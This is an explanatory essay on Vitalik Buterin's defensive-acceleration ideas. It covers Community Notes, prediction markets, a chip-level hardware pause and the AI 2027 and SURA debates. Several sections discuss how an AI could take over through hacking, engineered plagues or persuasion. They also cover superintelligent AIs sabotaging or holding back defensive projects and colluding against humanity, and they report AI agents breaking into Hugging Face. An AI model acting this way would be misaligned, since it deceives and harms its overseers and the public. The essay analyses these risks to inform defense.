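Buterin was more worried than the foundation about Ethereum itself. Halvorsen (2026) reports that he described BLS12-381, the elliptic curve that Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks of transactions, as "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". He was relying on unverified rumors, so his remark is a reason for caution rather than evidence of an attack. He also said that Ethereum's developers had shifted their plans toward cryptography based on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse and don't use elliptic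 curves.

Buterin warned in October that AI might weaken cryptography, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, he thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, but some may need longer keys and stronger settings, which would make them slower. This fits his optimism about verification, since developers can use AI to remove mistakes from their code while moving to safer mathematics. The danger is greatest during the move, when attackers may learn of a weakness before everyone has upgraded.

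The secrecy is awkward for d/acc because volunteers who maintain open-source software have to guess what to fix, while a few companies and one government know. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they withheld their methods to avoid helping attackers. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian criticizes this arrangement in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), arguing that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already halted the labs' AI cryptography research. Publishing everything at once would probably have been worse, but naming the affected cryptographic methods without explaining the attacks might have helped defenders more than attackers.

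### Info: notes that opponents agree on

Volunteers write the notes that Community Notes attaches to posts on X, and they also rate one another's work. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win every dispute. X instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The core of its published algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

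Here μ is the average across all ratings, and i_u is how generous each rater tends to be. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a spectrum of opinion, which the algorithm estimates from past ratings, not from anyone's stated politics. Their product is high when the rater and the note are on the same side of that spectrum. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal after allowing for opinion. In the basic version, X shows the note publicly if i_n reaches about 0.4.

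In a simplified example, 1 means helpful, 0 means unhelpful, μ is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous. There are 900 raters on the left, with f_u = 1, and 100 on the right, with f_u = −1. Everyone on the left rates a partisan note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, so its average is 0.9. The formula fits these ratings with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.1, and the note stays hidden. A second note also averages 0.9, but its average is the same on each side. It gets f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5, so it appears. The real algorithm also penalizes large values, especially of i_n, so a note needs a fair amount of support before its score rises.

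The notes reduce engagement with a post once they appear. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a public note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. The effect over a post's lifetime was much smaller, because most sharing happens before a note is attached.

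Coverage is a bigger weakness. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. Many of these were presumably poor, but the requirement for agreement also delays or blocks accurate notes on the most divisive subjects, where readers may need them most. Buterin would like browsers to offer something similar across the internet. That would also reduce the system's dependence on X, which can change the rules or end the program at any time.

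### Info: putting a price on what will happen

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Someone with good reason to think the probability is 80% expects to gain 20 cents per contract, and their buying pushes the price up. The price thus reflects knowledge that people might never explain publicly. During the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, a market on Polymarket, the best-known site, helped Buterin see how much each new report mattered.

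In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin identified low trading volume as a major flaw of prediction markets. Few people bet on any but the most prominent events, so a price may reflect little knowledge and a small sum can move it. He suggested letting AIs trade in the neglected markets. Polymarket has grown enormously since then, but researchers at Columbia University estimated in November 2025 that about a quarter of its trading over three years was probably wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy.

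Markets also need someone to decide what happened. In 2025 traders on Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit by a certain date. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote of people who hold a particular cryptocurrency, and they decided it was not a suit. A system meant to clarify the facts was itself subject to the kind of disagreement that distinguishes info defense from cyber defense, and some of the voters could have bet on the outcome.

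Buterin has become less happy with how people use prediction markets. In February 2026 he worried that they were coming to focus on sports betting and short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, which attract customers but produce little information useful to society. A market that gave early warning of a pandemic would be far more valuable, but it would attract traders only if someone paid to keep it active through the years without one.

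## Applying the scheme to AI risk

In *d/acc*, Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world, and matches three possible routes to three kinds of defense:

- If it hacks people's computers, the answer is cyber defense.
- If it creates a "super-plague", the answer is bio defense.
- If it persuades people to trust it, or to distrust each other, the answer is info defense.

The next step is to find where defenses are weak and strengthen them. This doesn't require knowing what an AI would want, and most of the work also helps against human attackers, so it can be worthwhile even for people who consider an AI takeover unlikely. The list has no route for macro-physical defense, but an AI might, for example, shut down the power grid, and towns with their own power and food would hold out longer.

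How much a defense helps depends on whether the AI needs every route to work or only one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three routes has an independent 50% chance of working. An AI that needs all three succeeds 12.5% of the time, while an AI that needs only one succeeds 87.5% of the time. If better cyber defense cuts the chance of successful hacking to 10%, these chances fall to 2.5% and 77.5%. Excellent protection in one area is therefore a poor substitute for decent protection in all of them, unless the AI's plan depends on that area.

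### What the 2023 essay proposed

Buterin acknowledged in *My techno-optimism* that his four kinds of defense did not yet deal with superintelligence itself. One existing proposal was for a single international consortium to build it. He thought such a body would naturally become a minimal world government, and that people didn't trust anyone enough to give them that power.

Buterin's evidence was nine polls in which more respondents chose delaying AI than letting one group monopolize it. He had asked about a company, a government and a multinational body, so the result does not come from dislike of one particular kind of monopolist. But each poll was small, and the question left out other possibilities, such as several competing AIs. Buterin wondered whether banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring all permitted models to be open source might be more popular than licensing a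 few developers.

Buterin was also unhappy with futures in which superintelligent AIs treat people well. When he asked people for an appealing future with superintelligence, they most often named Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, but even there the machines make the important decisions and humans are more or less pets. He did not expect humans to stay in charge by giving orders, either. He compared a superintelligence to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old but could probably talk the child into signing a release.

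Buterin preferred building AI that extends human thought instead of replacing it. This would start with ordinary tools, such as image software in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the time for an exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to computers. He argued that human feedback at each step would leave less high-level planning to the AI and so give it fewer chances to pursue something people don't want.

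Buterin admitted that the later stages "get weird". Some of the changes would be irreversible, they might favor people who are already powerful, and a brain implant could let someone else read or alter a person's thoughts. He therefore wanted a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work.

Buterin argued that societies that let AI run things would outperform those that insisted on human control. The same competition may work against merged minds, and he didn't resolve this difficulty. If the human half of a merged mind is slower, competition would favor leaving it out. Merging also requires great advances in neuroscience and medicine, which might take much longer than building a superintelligence.

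### If AI arrives before the defenses

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that the world could build all these defenses if it had fifty years, but that AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them three years after that. In that case, speeding up good technology wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin conceded in *d/acc* that his 2023 essay had offered little on this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

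Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation because it tends to be designed around current technology. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about $6 million to train a model close to the best available. Buterin also thought that militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

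His first answer was legal liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. User liability would reward companies for building tools that reliably follow a user's intentions, which he compares to "mecha suits for the human mind". Since many users could not pay for a disaster, he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give laboratories and data centers a financial reason to secure their machines.

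Liability works best for harms that a defendant can afford to compensate. Courts award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people. Insurers might demand precautions in advance, but only precautions worth up to the amount they expect to pay out.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin favored a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received valid signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the chips would stop within about a week.

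The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Buterin suggested that the chips might also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would prevent the bodies from secretly passing signatures to a favored user. He would exempt consumer devices, and thought the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

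This design removes the military exemption that worried him, at least for hardware that contains the lock. However, it gives each of the three bodies a veto over much of the economy, and any of them could use that veto to extract concessions. Buterin says that having the ability to pause would do developers little harm, but this is true only if the bodies chosen would not abuse it.

The lock would also take time to install. Suppose that computing power doubles every year, all new chips have the lock, and nobody retires old ones. Unlocked chips would still provide 12.5% of the total after three years, so a 90% cut would become possible only in the fourth year and a 99% cut in the seventh. Faster growth or early retirement of old chips would shorten this. But the lock would still help little with a superintelligence that is three years away unless governments began almost at once or had a cruder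 way to shut down existing data centers.

Buterin described both measures as temporary, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what requires a supercomputer today. They are meant to gain time to build defenses. He thought one year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

### Could a superintelligence get around the defenses?

Extra time is less useful if an AI can find a route that nobody has protected. This was a central issue in the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its endings, a company builds superintelligent AIs and wrongly believes they are aligned, meaning their goals match what people want. The AIs win the trust of political leaders and then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

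Buterin replied that July. He expected AI to take longer, but accepted the scenario's fast timeline for the sake of argument. He questioned whether the AIs would succeed at the end. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could install sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in buildings by then. An attack with engineered diseases would still be extremely dangerous, but it would be unlikely to wipe out humanity cleanly. He wanted everyone to have a locally running AI that is loyal to them, to protect them from manipulation.

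Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, posted the reply as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. In the discussion there, Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that humans could anticipate. He also pointed out that AIs would be designing the new defenses, so if all the best AIs were working together against humanity, they could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a bad one.

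Tom Davidson was more optimistic about catching such sabotage. He suggested that a company could ask its AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, people would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He noted that OpenAI could neglect reforms that would limit its own power without the public concluding that it was malicious. He expected a company's employees to be just as unsure about their AI.

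The two also disagreed about how close a trustworthy rival would have to be. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, and that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because an AI takeover that depends on building physical infrastructure would take years. Lukas Finnveden added that several superintelligences might not help if all were misaligned, because they could cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

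Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, questioned whether defenses appear in time even when the danger grows gradually. Some chatbot users had developed delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of them. This is a fair criticism of the idea that defense will keep pace automatically, and it supports Buterin's view that people have to choose to build defenses.

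Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that real events would be messier than the scenario, that longer timelines would leave more room for defense, and that relying on one dominant AI was dangerous. But he denied that people can always protect potential victims instead of pursuing attackers. Police look for murderers because nobody can make everyone impossible to kill, and he thought superintelligence similarly required the most powerful AIs to be trustworthy. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing who would build the defenses, and when.

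The objection is strongest against defenses that people plan to get from a superintelligence they cannot trust. It is weaker against defenses already in place, such as installed air filters, because an AI can't withhold them. But these defenses protect only against attacks that someone anticipated. The hardware pause may stop an AI even if nobody has guessed its plan, provided that people notice the danger early enough to use it.

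### Spreading AI or restricting it

Buterin's defense against a dominant AI depends on other people having capable AIs too. Releasing an open-weight model is the simplest way to provide them, but the developer can't then recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this makes such models unsafe and writes in a heading of *AI #176 Part 2* that nothing can fix it.

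In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin answers that concentrating power may also be irreversible, since AI surveillance could make a tyranny permanent. Wider access to AI models also has defensive uses. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to investigate the breach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*.

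Buterin doesn't think spreading AI widely will keep power balanced for long. His experience with Ethereum taught him that decentralization takes constant effort. The share of the network running one popular program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people worked to reduce it. A superintelligence that improves itself could pull ahead much faster than software gains users, and humans might then be too weak to restore the balance.

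Buterin's 2023 suggestion to ban the most advanced systems and open up the rest would avoid some of both dangers, but someone would still have to decide where to draw the line and enforce it. He expected that only a powerful world government could stop every small group from eventually building a superintelligence. The hardware pause would partly help, because it would also stop downloaded models that run on large numbers of locked chips, but it would not affect a model small enough for a home computer.

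### Who pays for protection?

The shortage of money for public goods is especially serious in AI, where a company can earn a fortune by building a more capable model. Liability would give companies a reason to spend more on safety, since they might otherwise owe damages. Buterin also hoped that cryptocurrency users would be early customers for defensive tools, since they like trying new technology and have money to protect.

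For projects that still cannot support themselves, Buterin proposed deep funding, his system of human jurors and competing AI models. Jurors compare projects instead of estimating each one's value to humanity because, as he explains in *d/acc*, people struggle with such estimates. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. People find it easier to judge which of two projects contributed more to a third.

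The comparisons let money reach work that few people notice. Suppose a secure messaging app receives $100, and jurors attribute 30% of its value to an encryption library and 20% of the library's value to a mathematics package. The app keeps $70, the library gets $24 and the package gets $6. This could help with quadratic funding's tendency to reward popular projects, but it only divides money already donated. Buterin's proposal does not solve the separate problem of raising enough to compete with the profits from AI.

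### Should safety-minded companies stay ahead?

In autumn 2026, Buterin and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over these points. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), published on 31 October, distinguishes two plans. Plan A is a worldwide pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades. The AI Futures Project had published its own version of Plan A in July. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) describes that version as essentially an arms control deal between the United States and China.

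Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously try to stay in the lead. When their AIs are on the brink of superintelligence, they stop together for as long as their lead allows, perhaps two months or six, and use those AIs to work on alignment. They release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander considers this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better.

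SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the view that careful companies should stop now, whatever others do, and that their employees should quit. Alexander objects that this gives up the chance to carry out Plan C while doing little or nothing to make Plan A more likely.

Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), stressing that he had only medium confidence in his views. He argued that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls for America to win the race, because under both, people who think they are the good guys are supposed to build dangerous AI first. Against the plan, he cited an old essay in which Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", which works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing to superintelligence fails this test because it is open to anyone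 who considers themselves trustworthy. His preference for technologies that protect better than they destroy follows much the same principle.

Alexander replied that he too wants a pause that everyone joins, and would settle for one among the careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He compared SURA to asking good people to desert Ukraine's army because war is evil. Ben Pace quoted this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) and instead imagined drug cartels arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a militia that plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it as well.

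The two comparisons differ over how much danger the better side adds. Suppose a careless company that wins the AI race has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one 30%. If the careful company joins the race and has a 60% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 50% to 38%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this adds 15 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 53%, higher than if it had stayed out. These numbers are invented, and the dispute is hard to settle largely because nobody knows the real ones.

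AI companies have options between racing and quitting for good. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could stop developing more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose only part of its lead. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz sides against Alexander but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

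Buterin's own alternative is to spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, among several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control the whole model. Like the weekly signatures, the sandbox would require several groups to cooperate instead of relying on trust in one. It would therefore be hard to set up in the situation Alexander designed Plan C for, where the main competitors have already failed to agree.
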